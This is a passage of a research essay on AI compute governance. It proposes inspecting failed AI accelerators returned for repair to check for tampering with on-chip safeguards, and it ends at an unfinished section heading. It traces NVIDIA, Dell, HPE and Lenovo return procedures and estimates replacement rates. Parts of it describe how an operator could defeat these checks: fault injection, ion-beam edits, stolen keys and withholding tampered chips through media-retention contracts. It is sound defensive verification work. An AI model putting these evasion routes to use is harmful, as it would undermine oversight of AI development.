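# Using routine repair and returns of AI chips as inspection opportunities

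## Why inspect chips that are already being replaced?

The largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of AI accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. Some fail every year, and technicians replace them and send many of the old ones back to the manufacturer. Inspectors could check the removed accelerators for tampering with their security functions, and nobody would have to switch off a working machine. The check would matter if governments or treaty partners came to rely on those functions to enforce rules on AI.

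The best-known accelerators, which most people in the field just call chips, are NVIDIA's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains that they differ from gaming cards in having fast connections between chips. These connections let hundreds or thousands of chips train a single model together for weeks or months, repeatedly adjusting the numbers, called weights, that make up the model.

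Chips are a better basis for rules than software because they are easier to track and software can be copied by anyone. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that only a few companies design and make advanced chips, and that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A regulator could monitor those chips without monitoring the ones in phones, cars and laptops.

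### Safeguards inside the chip

An on-chip safeguard is a function built into a chip to enforce a rule or report whether the chip's owner is following it. Ordinary products already have similar functions. For example, CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that the iPhone's hardware blocks unauthorized applications and that Google uses a hardware-based check to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers.

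Most proposals for AI chips start from secure boot. When the chip powers up, it checks the cryptographic signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and starts only if the signature is from an approved party. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that this step matters because approved firmware can constrain what the chip does afterward and can sign its reports with a secret key stored in the hardware. Designers could build on this by adding a log of the chip's activity, a license that expires, or a location check.

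The location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. The chip's answer includes its authenticated identity, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometers from the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method as a way to tell whether an exported chip has stayed with its intended buyer.

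All of this assumes that the chip is intact. Tampering means physically altering a chip, or the board it sits on, to disable or falsify a safeguard. The party best placed to do this is the operator, the company or government body that runs the data center and whose compliance is in question. The operator has the chip in its own building for years. Engineers have mostly worked to protect a chip's user from outsiders, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, but a chip that reports on its user has to resist tampering by that user.

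The known attacks are within reach of a well-equipped laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several from earlier work. A well-timed voltage or laser pulse can make a circuit skip a check, and a focused ion beam can edit the circuit after manufacture. Probes can read out secrets. A stolen key would be especially useful, because another machine could use it to impersonate the chip to the location server or to sign a false log of the chip's activity.

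Today's chip protections would probably not hold against a determined owner. Baker and colleagues call the track record of hardware security features mixed at best, and note several cases where individual researchers with small budgets got around the protections of leading companies. NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has secure boot and can sign statements about its own firmware. But Ansari cites a finding by the research organization RAND that NVIDIA designed these features for cloud customers who share a machine, and that they do not protect the GPU from physical attack.

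Shavit accepts all this, and takes it as common knowledge among hardware security specialists that unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's signature checks. But he argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspector, especially if the maker has used packaging that shows interference. On this view, a breakable safeguard can still be useful, provided it is tamper-evident, which O'Gara and colleagues define as letting an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply, without necessarily preventing it. Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that secure boot must be at least tamper-evident, and that random inspections must back it up unless it is also tamper-proof.

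This argument has two weaknesses. First, O'Gara and colleagues warn that as chips grow more complex, attackers have more trouble finding the feature they want to disable, but defenders also have more trouble finding what an attacker has hidden. "Nearly impossible to hide" is therefore more a hope about well-packaged future chips than a measured result on present ones. Second, the argument depends on the operator's motive. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", an operator who will break the rules only if it can go on looking compliant. Later detection deters such an operator, but not a government that is ready to break an agreement openly.

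### How a chip inspection would work

Shavit's paper contains the clearest published procedure. The inspector in it could be a domestic regulator or another country's government; a manufacturer or an accredited auditor could fill the role too. It goes like this:

1. The inspector draws a chip at random from the list of everything the operator owns, and asks for it by serial number.
2. The operator produces the chip and the inspector confirms the number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip so that it is legible both electronically and by eye. A match shows that this is the chip drawn, and that the operator has not quietly resold it.
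3. The inspector reads the chip's logs. In Shavit's scheme the firmware occasionally captures the weights held in the chip's memory and keeps a short fingerprint of them, which the inspector compares with the training records that the operator has handed over.
4. The inspector checks that nobody has physically tampered with the logging machinery, including the part that authenticates the firmware.

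The third step depends on the last, because a log from a doctored chip is worthless as evidence. Everything else depends on the first step. Since the operator cannot predict which chips will be drawn, a modest sample has a good chance of including at least one with evidence of a forbidden training run. The sample size needed depends on the size of that run.

Inspectors can examine the chips in the data center, which makes sense when several of the chips drawn for inspection are in one building. Or the operator can remove sensitive parts such as storage and ship the chips to a neutral site. Shavit expects security-conscious operators to prefer shipping because it keeps foreign inspectors out of their server rooms. Shipping is also much like a repair return, in which a part leaves the building without the customer's data and an outsider opens it elsewhere.

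In the same year, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) described a similar measure called "tampering detection inspections". Inspectors choose a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers, the operator gives them access, and they check the chips for tampering. Baker would inspect storage sites as well as data centers, and would include new chips from the factory. He adds video surveillance and human sources, and recommends short notice and random timing to prevent cover-ups. He tentatively considers this combination highly reliable. He bases that judgment on how well comparable methods have worked for nuclear material and missiles, but inspectors in those fields generally know what a violation looks like, and nobody has the same experience with altered AI chips.

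Later reviews suggest that the logistics are probably workable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that all chips entering or leaving a data center pass through jointly monitored gateways. It rates this as highly feasible, with less than two years of preparation. It finds that existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could watch the feeds. It also proposes pointing cameras at the chips inside the data center to show that nobody is removing or modifying them.

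Ansari's broader review, from April 2026, sorts 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. Of the six for verifying an operator's claims, only physical inspection is rated currently deployable. Most of the other five, such as cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, still need research. Ansari cautions that inspections take many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

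"Deployable" here means only that a trained person can be sent into a building to look at hardware, as inspectors have done in other fields for decades. That person may not be able to tell a skillfully altered chip from a sound one. Ansari cites a scheme of audit levels by Brundage and colleagues whose top level includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware samples and monitoring designed to catch active deception. Brundage and colleagues do not think it is feasible yet.

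Without inspections, states might resort to more drastic measures. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers what happens if states stop trusting chip monitoring. They might demand to see every workload. As a last resort, they might power off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, but they would then lose the chips' economic value.

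### Starting from the repair bench

Chips picked at random for inspection will mostly be in use, so inspecting them interrupts the operator's data-center work. Baker counts this interruption among the direct costs of any inspection regime. The proposal is therefore to begin with chips that are already out of service for repair. Someone has diagnosed a fault, removed the chip and arranged a replacement, so inspecting it adds little further interruption.

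Part of the process for inspecting replaced chips already exists, since NVIDIA has a failure analysis team that examines boards returned by customers and reports back within days. The team looks for why a part broke, not whether someone altered it on purpose, but both investigations start with the same board in the same lab. Any serious protection scheme also has to allow for repairs. O'Gara and colleagues note that a sealed enclosure around the chips could stop staff from reaching them for maintenance. If the operator may open the seal to replace a failed part, an inspector would want to know about each opening anyway.

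No published design appears to be devoted to this idea, and there is no sign that anyone has tried it on AI chips. The closest measure is what Baker calls "elimination inspections", in which inspectors watch chips being destroyed at the end of their lives. These happen at a similar point in a chip's life, but Baker uses them to check that chips reported as destroyed have not gone to a secret data center, not to look for tampering.

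The main difficulty is selection bias, because the operator being inspected chooses what counts as faulty. An operator with altered chips can keep them running, or throw them away when they break, and send the inspector only clean ones.

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers of eight chips each. It has tampered with 1,000 of the chips, and its technicians replace 4,000 chips a year. These numbers are invented to illustrate the scale.

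A thousand chips are only 1% of the fleet, but they could support a large training run. Shavit assumes that an H100 running without interruption performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 1,000 of them would perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year. That is three times the level at which, as Ansari notes, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Real training runs leave much of a chip's capacity unused, so the true figure would be lower. Ansari thinks it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips individually, so the example supposes that the operator has found a cheaper method than an ion beam.

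If tampered and untouched chips failed at the same rate, and the operator sent in every failed chip, about 40 of the 4,000 chips replaced each year would be tampered.

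## What happens to an accelerator after it is declared faulty?

Suppose the memory is starting to fail on an NVIDIA H100 in an eight-GPU server, one of the 4,000 chips that the operator in this example replaces each year. The chip stays with the operator for most of the process. The operator's software detects the fault, and the operator's staff run the tests. The manufacturer normally gets involved only when the operator asks for help or a replacement.

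### From the first error to the support case

The first sign of a fault is often an Xid message, a numbered error report from NVIDIA's driver. Many are harmless or point to a bug in a program, and NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage* lists a recommended response to each of the common ones. Xid 45, for instance, usually needs no action. Xid 79 means that the GPU has "fallen off the bus", so the server can no longer reach it, and staff should take the server out of service and report the problem.

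Operators can also check for faults proactively. NVIDIA's management software for its large systems can test a server before and after each job. If a server fails the test before a job, the software marks the server for draining and returns the job to the queue. These tests are off by default.

Draining a server means giving it no new work and waiting for its current jobs to end. Staff can then reset the faulty GPU, which clears its hardware and software state and sometimes fixes the problem. An inspector who arrives after the reset should not expect to find the model the chip was processing.

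If the fault persists, staff run diagnostics. The longest version of a general health test takes about 30 minutes. The more important test is NVIDIA's field diagnostic, which the company calls its authoritative tool for judging GPU health. Customers usually have to run it before they can get a return merchandise authorization (RMA), the manufacturer's approval to send back a faulty product for replacement.

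For memory faults, NVIDIA publishes the thresholds. An H100 keeps its working data in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of banks, each with many rows of cells. Extra check bits let the chip correct small errors as they occur. When an error is too large to correct, the chip retires the damaged row and uses a spare one in its place, a process called row remapping. The spares eventually run out. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, the chip raises a failure flag in any of these cases:

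- It tries to remap a row in a bank where it has already remapped eight.
- It tries to remap a row that it has remapped before, even if the bank is still below that limit.
- It has already made 512 remappings in total.

The GPU qualifies for return once the field diagnostic confirms the flag. The L2 cache, a smaller and faster memory on the processor itself, has a separate threshold of more than four distinct uncorrectable errors in a bank that can only detect errors, or more than two in a bank that can also correct single-bit errors.

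NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can also switch to a spare memory channel. The GPU tries this on the third remapping attempt in the same bank, if it has a spare channel left. If the switch works, the GPU is ready for use again, so some Blackwell chips will stay in service with damage that might eventually have led to an H100 being returned.

The thresholds make it harder to dispute whether a chip's memory has failed. An inspector could also read the flag directly, through the server's operating system or a separate management channel.

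Other faults take more judgment to identify. Some GPUs malfunction in use but pass the field diagnostic, and others are too broken to run it. For these cases, NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023), a guide to its Tesla line of data-center GPUs, asks customers to show that the rest of the server is not causing the problem. They should check the power cables, remove and reinstall the board, try a good board in its place, and try the suspect board in another machine. The operator's staff may therefore have installed and removed the board in two servers before anyone else sees it. The checklist also includes a question about obvious physical damage, which only the customer is there to answer.

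### Approval

The operator now opens a support case. NVIDIA starts an RMA only after one of its support engineers has confirmed that the customer is entitled to support and has determined through troubleshooting that the part needs replacing. The engineer relies heavily on logs and test results that the operator supplies.

The manufacturer can refuse a return, but it does not normally ask for one. *Keep Your GPU* (2024), a service contract from the server maker Dell, mentions two exceptions, safety recalls and "proactive" replacements, in which Dell replaces affected parts at its own discretion. Those returns would be unusually valuable to an inspector because the operator has not chosen them.

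The route is longer if a company other than NVIDIA built the server. Under NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025), NVIDIA will help the customer find the fault, but the customer has to get the replacement GPU through the server's maker. A faulty H100 from a Dell server therefore goes to Dell first, and NVIDIA can analyze the failure only if Dell passes the part on.

### What the technician takes out

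Technicians swap a replaceable unit, the smallest assembly that the manufacturer supports changing on site. Depending on the server's design, this unit may include more than a single chip.

In an eight-GPU H100 server, technicians replace a single GPU together with its attached heatsink. Dell has them power off the server, remove the fans, slide out the tray that holds the GPUs, undo four screws and lift the module off its baseboard. Lenovo's *Remove an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module* describes a similar procedure for its own server, and calls for a trained technician, a second person and a lift that can support 181 kilograms. Lenovo also warns technicians not to separate the heatsink from the GPU. This limits what an inspector can see on site, because the heatsink covers the top of the chip and any modifications there.

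For the older A100 version of its server, by contrast, Dell replaces the entire baseboard. The new board arrives with eight GPUs already installed, so replacing one faulty GPU also removes the other seven.

Rack-scale systems fall in between. An NVIDIA GB200 rack has 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. For a rack of the later GB300 generation, Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* include instructions for replacing a compute tray but not for replacing an individual GPU. For another system in this family, Lenovo has the technician remove the board that carries the GPUs and return it whole. These systems are becoming more tightly integrated. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, write that NVIDIA treats the whole rack as a single accelerator in its Vera Rubin generation and that the trays have no internal cables.

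An inspector would see more chips if operators returned larger units. If the operator in the example had four-GPU trays instead of eight-GPU servers, and each of the 4,000 faults led to the return of a full tray, up to 16,000 chips would come out each year. About 160 of them would have been tampered with, instead of 40, and three-quarters of the 16,000 would have no fault of their own. But a vendor might repair a tray on the operator's premises by replacing a board inside it, and then the chips without faults would stay there.

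Who replaces a faulty chip affects whether anyone outside the operator's company sees it removed. On its own-brand DGX servers, NVIDIA lets customers replace parts such as fans, power supplies and drives, but GPUs are not on the list of customer-replaceable parts for the DGX H100 or on the much shorter list for the DGX GB200. For customers who pay extra, NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services* include engineers who come to the site to replace hardware, in some regions within four hours of the diagnosis. These engineers would see the chip removed, but large operators may well have trained technicians of their own, who could do the work with no outsider present.

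### Shipment and failure analysis

In an advance replacement, the manufacturer ships the new part before the old one comes back, so the server can be running again quickly while the failed chip is still in a storeroom. NVIDIA requires the customer to ship the old part within 10 days of receiving the new one, and pays for shipping both ways if the customer uses an approved carrier and the goods have export clearance. Dell's *In Services Parts Return* sets the same 10-day limit.

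A customer who misses the deadline faces a commercial penalty. Dell may suspend the warranty service or charge the current standard price of the part. NVIDIA's 2025 terms excuse the company from any support obligation it cannot meet because a customer failed to return parts. They also treat a customer who keeps a networking part for more than 10 days as having bought the replacement, but that clause does not cover GPUs. These penalties would not stop an operator with something to hide. In the example, about 40 tampered chips fail each year, and paying full price for their replacements would mean buying the equivalent of 0.04% of the fleet.

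When the part arrives, the vendor tries to reproduce the fault, but often can't. *No Trouble Found RMA*, a support article by the server vendor Exxact, counts at least 25 of the company's own repair tickets in which a GPU or other component was returned as defective and then passed full diagnostics. Exxact does not give the total number of returns, so we can't calculate a rate. One reason a returned part may pass is that reseating it, changing its cables or shipping it can make the fault disappear. A chip that still works is useful to an inspector, who can start it up and read its identity and logs.

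NVIDIA then looks for the root cause, mainly to improve its products. The vendor decides whether a repairable part goes back into the stock of replacements or is sold as refurbished, and it scraps the rest. For example, customers of Dell's GPU service give up ownership of the parts they send back, and Dell may handle them under its standard policies, with no duty to return them or erase the data on them. At that stage an inspector would need the vendor's permission, and under terms like Dell's the operator would have little say.

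### Ways out of the flow

A chip can drop out of this process at several stages. A withheld chip is one that has failed or been removed but that the operator does not return. The most formal way to withhold a chip is a media retention contract, under which the customer gets a replacement and keeps the failed part because it might still hold sensitive data. Vendors designed these contracts for disk drives and later extended them to other components. Whether they cover GPUs depends on the vendor.

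According to *Keep sensitive data safe* from HPE (Hewlett Packard Enterprise), another server maker, customers with its broader retention service may keep processors, memory and system boards. They must now return defective GPUs, GPU trays and baseboards with built-in GPUs, though customers who bought the service before May 1, 2025 may still keep GPU cards.

Dell has a similar rule, with an exception for the US government. Dell's *Keep Your Hard Drive for Enterprise/Keep Your Components for Enterprise* (2023) excludes GPUs and GPU baseboards in PowerEdge servers from the parts customers can keep. But federal customers can pay a fee to keep their GPUs, according to a Dell datasheet (2024). The separate contract for this option allows one such repair per server over its term and caps the total at 5% of the customer's covered GPUs. For the example fleet, that cap would be 5,000 chips, more than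 the operator replaces in a year. The cap may protect Dell's supply of returned parts, but it would not force the operator to return the 40 tampered chips.

NVIDIA's wording is broader. Its *Media Retention Services* (2023) offers customers with DGX A100 and H100 systems a comprehensive plan for keeping defective media in "all components within the covered system", a phrase also used in the 2020 version. Read literally, this includes the GPUs, which contain large amounts of memory, but NVIDIA also limits the service to "eligible" components without listing them. An earlier service, described in NVIDIA's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* (2018), let customers who were upgrading an early DGX keep the whole sled of old GPUs if they needed to for security reasons. The British reseller Scan still offers the comprehensive plan in 2026, on a page that also covers the newer DGX B200 (Scan's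 *NVIDIA DGX Systems Support*). Most likely, then, some DGX customers can keep failed GPU assemblies, while most customers of HPE and Dell cannot.

Keeping a failed part still creates records. HPE's customers must tell HPE in advance that they intend to keep a part, give HPE the information on its label, and then destroy it or take it permanently out of use. Dell can ask for the part's identification and can cancel its GPU contract with a customer who requests far more replacements than the normal failure rate would explain. An inspector with access to these records would know that a particular chip had failed and that the operator still had it or had destroyed it.

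An operator could also replace a failed chip from its own spares without opening a support case, and the manufacturer would have no record of the failure. NVIDIA sells spares that DGX customers store and manage themselves, but the list for the DGX A100 consists of items like fans, drives and memory, not GPUs. An operator could still build up its own stock of GPUs by buying more than it installs.

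Chips also outlive their warranties and support contracts. NVIDIA's support ends when the term runs out or the product changes hands, which affects many second-hand chips. The owner then has little reason to send a failed GPU to NVIDIA and may scrap it, strip it for parts or take it to an independent repair shop, as some owners in China do. While a support contract lasts, NVIDIA's terms provide for a yearly count of the customer's installed products and reserve the right to check it on site. The count is for billing, but it is also an independent record of what the operator had.

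The last group has no outside manufacturer to return chips to. Google designs its own TPUs and Amazon its own Trainium accelerators, and both companies run them in their own data centers. Such an operator can diagnose, repair and scrap its chips internally. Suppliers may examine some of the failures, but the operator would choose what they see. An inspector would have to examine these chips where the operator repairs them.

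### Where an inspector could step in

Inspectors can examine a chip at six points in the return process. Waiting longer generally makes access easier, because the chip leaves the operator's buildings, but it also means losing evidence.

| Place | Who holds the chip | What is already lost |
|---|---|---|
| In the drained server | Operator | The work in the chip's memory, if staff have reset it |
| On the operator's bench, right after removal | Operator, perhaps with a vendor's engineer present | All data that needs power to survive, and the chip's connections to its server and neighbors |
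| At the operator's loading dock | Operator, then the carrier | Certainty about what anyone did to the chip in storage, which can last 10 days or more |
| At the vendor's receiving dock | Server maker or NVIDIA | Certainty that the chip arrived as it left, and sometimes the fault itself |
| In the failure analysis lab | NVIDIA or its contractor | Any traces that earlier handling and tests have disturbed |
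| After repair, or at the scrapyard | Vendor, refurbisher or recycler | Parts and firmware that technicians have replaced, and possibly the link to the original operator |

The vendor's receiving dock is probably the best default place to inspect a returned chip. It is the first place where the operator no longer controls the chip, and the vendor already has staff there who open the boxes. However, the operator has the chip alone before shipment and could damage it to disguise an alteration. A vendor's engineer could shorten that period by recording the serial number and sealing the chip in a tamper-evident bag as soon as it comes out of the server. The seal would not protect against anything the operator did before the engineer arrived.

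## How many chips pass through repair each year?

The example fleet replaces 4,000 of its 100,000 chips a year, or 4%. Published reliability figures for GPUs run from about a tenth of that rate to several times as much, partly because they count different things:

- An error is a fault that the chip or its driver reports, such as an Xid message.
- An interruption is a fault that stops a job.
- A replacement is a chip that a technician takes out and swaps for another.

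Only replacements give an inspector a chip to examine, and they are far rarer than errors. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,821 critical errors in 895 days on 448 A100 GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Staff replaced four of those GPUs during that time. About 60% of the errors came from the unit that manages memory access, and a badly written program can trigger such errors on a healthy chip.

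Failures also far outnumber replacements. *HardwareDx* (2026), a paper on automated repair diagnosis, reports an average of 15 to 18 minutes between failures in a 100,000-GPU cluster. At the 18-minute rate, the example fleet would have about 29,200 failures a year, seven times its 4,000 replacements. Many of these failures would need no new hardware. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites data showing that restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Neither figure includes the failures that staff can fix by resetting a GPU.

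### Estimates from training runs

The best-known estimate is that about 9% of data-center GPUs fail each year. TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) repeats it, and it goes back to Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, a large language model, on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Over 54 days, GPU faults interrupted the training 148 times and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory interrupted it 72 times. The calculation is short:

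(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 = 1.34% of the GPUs in 54 days

1.34% × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9.1% a year

This assumes that each of the 220 faults ruined a different chip, which is unlikely. The 148 GPU faults include failures of NVLink, the connection between GPUs, where the broken part may be a switch or a connector. Some faults go away after a reset, and one bad chip can stop a job several times before anyone removes it. The calculation does leave out chips that failed a test while idle, but the result is still more useful as a rough ceiling than as an estimate of replacements.

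Meta's later figures are lower. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. They sort 678 interruptions by cause, condensed here:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the PCIe bus, including some GPUs and storage drives | 122 | 18.0% |
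| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Corrupted data and other numerical faults | 37 | 5.5% |
| Other GPU parts | 9 | 1.3% |
| Everything else, such as software bugs, maintenance and network cables | 244 | 36.0% |

The three categories that are clearly GPU faults (high-bandwidth memory, computation and other parts) account for 214 interruptions, or 32% of the total. If each server holds eight GPUs, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day is about 10.5 per 100 GPUs a year. At 32% of that, 3.3% of GPUs would fail each year, again assuming that every fault meant a failed GPU. Counting all the PCIe and numerical faults as failed GPUs too would raise the rate to 5.8%.

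Even so, Meta may not be replacing fewer chips now. Faulty GPU computation used to be the top cause of interruptions, and Salpekar and colleagues credit its decline partly to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Pulling suspect chips early would reduce interruptions but could increase replacements. They also estimate one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which is nearly three times the rate per GPU in the smaller job. If the mix of causes were the same, the ceiling would return to about 9%.

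Failure and repair rates can differ widely even between clusters with the same owner and design. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) compares two Meta clusters built from the same eight-GPU A100 servers. One had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the other 2.34. Staff also swapped GPUs about three times as often on the first cluster, possibly because its workloads were harder on the chips. Meta evidently tracks its swaps, but the paper gives only this ratio and not the number of chips swapped.

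Another common figure is that 2% to 5% of servers suffer a hardware failure each month (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *ReviveMoE*). It comes from Gershon, Seelam and colleagues (2024), *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*. IBM observed that about 2% of its servers crashed per month on average over two years, and 5% in the worst case. These figures count crashed servers, each with eight A100s, not failed chips.

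The most common cause of these crashes was a fault in the baseboard that holds the GPUs, which the vendor usually had to fix or replace. A crash rate of 2% of servers a month is 24% a year. If every crash meant one bad chip, operators would replace 3% of their chips annually. If the vendor instead swapped the whole baseboard with its eight GPUs, as Dell does for its A100 servers, the figure would be 24%. IBM's true number is hard to estimate from the crash rate because some crashes came from ordinary memory modules, which IBM's own staff replaced, and the rate leaves out GPU failures that did not crash the server.

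### Direct counts of replaced chips

Delta provides the clearest direct count for recent GPUs. Staff replaced four of its 448 A100s in 895 days, or 0.4% a year, and two of its 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.8% a year. With so few replacements, the true annual rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s.

Delta's conditions were also fairly gentle. Its GPUs are liquid-cooled, and average utilization was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. A company training large models would probably run its chips harder. The H100s in this study were part of a combined CPU and GPU module, so they may not fail in the same way as those in an ordinary eight-GPU server.

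Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the newer H100s as on the A100s. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100s having 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 40. But the H100s had almost none of the control-processor and NVLink errors that were common on the A100s. Staff replaced two H100s after memory faults that the chips could not repair with their spare rows, and four A100s that would not start up.

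Titan, a much older supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019, had far more replacements. It held 18,688 GPUs at a time, but *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) draws on records of more than 30,000 GPUs that served in it. That implies more than 11,000 replacements in nearly seven years, or roughly 9% of the machine a year. Staff replaced some GPUs before they failed, so there were fewer failures than replacements. In a cleaned version of the data, *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 4,220 GPUs out of 19,319 with at least one serious failure, which is about 3% a year if spread over Titan's whole life.

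No one appears to have published a count of replaced GPUs for rack-scale systems. The part that fails in these racks may not be a chip. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, found that the copper backplane connecting the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack was still unreliable after extensive testing. Operators also complained that the tools for diagnosing backplane faults were poor, so technicians may sometimes replace a tray whose chips still work.

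Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s, GPUs of the same Blackwell generation, in ordinary eight-GPU servers. That would mean replacing 22% of the chips a year if every failure required a new one, but many may not have. Five were NVLink errors and another five were problems such as poor performance. The standard remedy for the error codes that the cluster recorded was to restart the job, reset the GPU or reboot the server.

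### Warranty claims

The warranty claims in NVIDIA's accounts are a financial measure of returns. The company paid $81 million in claims in 2024 and $894 million in 2025, including $511 million in the last quarter, according to Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026). Sales also grew, but claims rose from 0.17% of product sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90% in the fourth. By comparison, American chip makers have averaged 0.37% over 23 years, according to Warranty Week's *U.S. Semiconductor Warranty Expenses* (2026).

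The 0.90% figure compares the cost of claims with sales revenue, so it is not the share of chips that failed. If replacing a GPU costs NVIDIA 25% of its selling price, claims worth 0.90% of sales would pay for replacements equal to 3.6% of the GPUs it sold that quarter. The real cost per claim is unknown, and NVIDIA's total also covers gaming cards. Many claims are for chips from earlier years, when the company sold fewer. Higher memory prices and tariffs have also made each repair more expensive.

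A single defective product can also dominate the total. NVIDIA's claims rose between 2009 and 2011 because of faulty laptop GPUs it had made in 2007 and 2008. The jump in 2025 is therefore good evidence that far more money is going into replacements and repairs, but weak evidence about how often a typical accelerator fails.

### A range for the example fleet

A defensible range is that 0.5% to 9% of chips are replaced each year. The low end is close to Delta's direct counts, and the high end comes from the Llama 3 calculation. For a large fleet of recent GPUs in heavy use, 1% to 4% seems most likely, though this is a judgment from a handful of sites, not a statistical estimate. The example fleet's 4% is plausible but somewhat high.

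The choice of rate matters a good deal for inspection. The table applies different rates to the example fleet, assuming that tampered chips fail as often as others and that the operator returns every failed chip.

| Annual replacement rate | Basis | Chips replaced | Tampered chips among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Near the direct counts on Delta | 500 | 5 |
| 3.3% | Meta's 2026 figures, if every clear GPU fault cost a chip | 3,300 | 33 |
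| 4% | The example | 4,000 | 40 |
| 9% | Llama 3, if every fault cost a chip | 9,000 | 90 |

These rates are for replacing one chip at a time. Where technicians swap a tray or baseboard, more chips leave service for each fault.

Some claims about GPU lifespans imply a much higher rate. TrendForce's article reports that data-center GPUs last only one to three years, which would mean replacing at least 33,000 of the example fleet's chips a year. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced this claim to a pseudonymous social media post quoting an anonymous Google architect, apparently from a paid interview. Goedecke counters with a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired an A100 server. An anonymous commenter also described an academic cluster that lost fewer than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or a little over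 3% a year at most. None of these claims, including the one-to-three-year lifespan, is careful evidence.

Operators may still retire working chips early because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. That would add to the number of chips returned, probably in large batches when operators refit a data center.

### Where failures cluster

Even if an operator returned every failed chip, the returned chips would not be a random sample of the fleet, because genuine failures cluster.

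Age is one reason failure rates vary. Reliability engineers often describe a "bathtub curve", with many failures in new equipment, fewer in middle age and more again as parts wear out. During testing before Delta opened to users, its GPUs produced a critical error about every 9 minutes. Afterward the interval was 1.4 hours, with no clear trend over the next two and a half years. Staff also replaced hardware during the testing. A new data center could therefore return many chips in its first months, when the operator has had little time to tamper with them.

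Chips from the same production batch can also share a weakness. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) divides Titan's GPUs into an old batch and a new one, and the old batch had many more failures. If an operator's tampered chips all came from a reliable batch, few of them would be returned, even if the operator made no attempt to hide them.

A GPU's position and workload also affect how likely it is to fail. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and GPUs at the top were less likely to survive than those at the bottom. In the coolest of the three levels, over 95% of GPUs lasted three years. Returns will therefore tend to overrepresent hot and heavily used chips. This could help an inspector find tampered chips if the operator ran them hard on a forbidden training job, but would make lightly used ones harder to find.

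A few servers also cause a large share of the problems. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, all 37 interruptions from corrupted data and other numerical faults came from seven servers. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job, though some exclusions were for slowness or as a precaution. If technicians replace several chips in a server with repeated faults, the returns will include more chips from that server than a random sample would.

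Failure rates also change from month to month for reasons unrelated to tampering. On the less reliable of the two Meta research clusters, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year. A driver bug caused many failures in late 2023, and network faults on a handful of servers caused a spike in the summer of 2024. Kokolis and colleagues also found that adding a new health check tended to raise the apparent failure rate, because it exposed faults that had probably existed already. If returns fell by half from one quarter to the next, an inspector would have reason to ask questions but would not have proof that the operator was withholding chips.

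## How much disruption would this avoid?

Inspecting a chip that is already out for repair causes little disruption, whereas pulling a healthy chip from a running server can stop a training job that uses thousands of other chips. Inspecting chips during repair avoids such stoppages, but operators are finding ways to make them much less disruptive.

### Why one missing chip can stop a job

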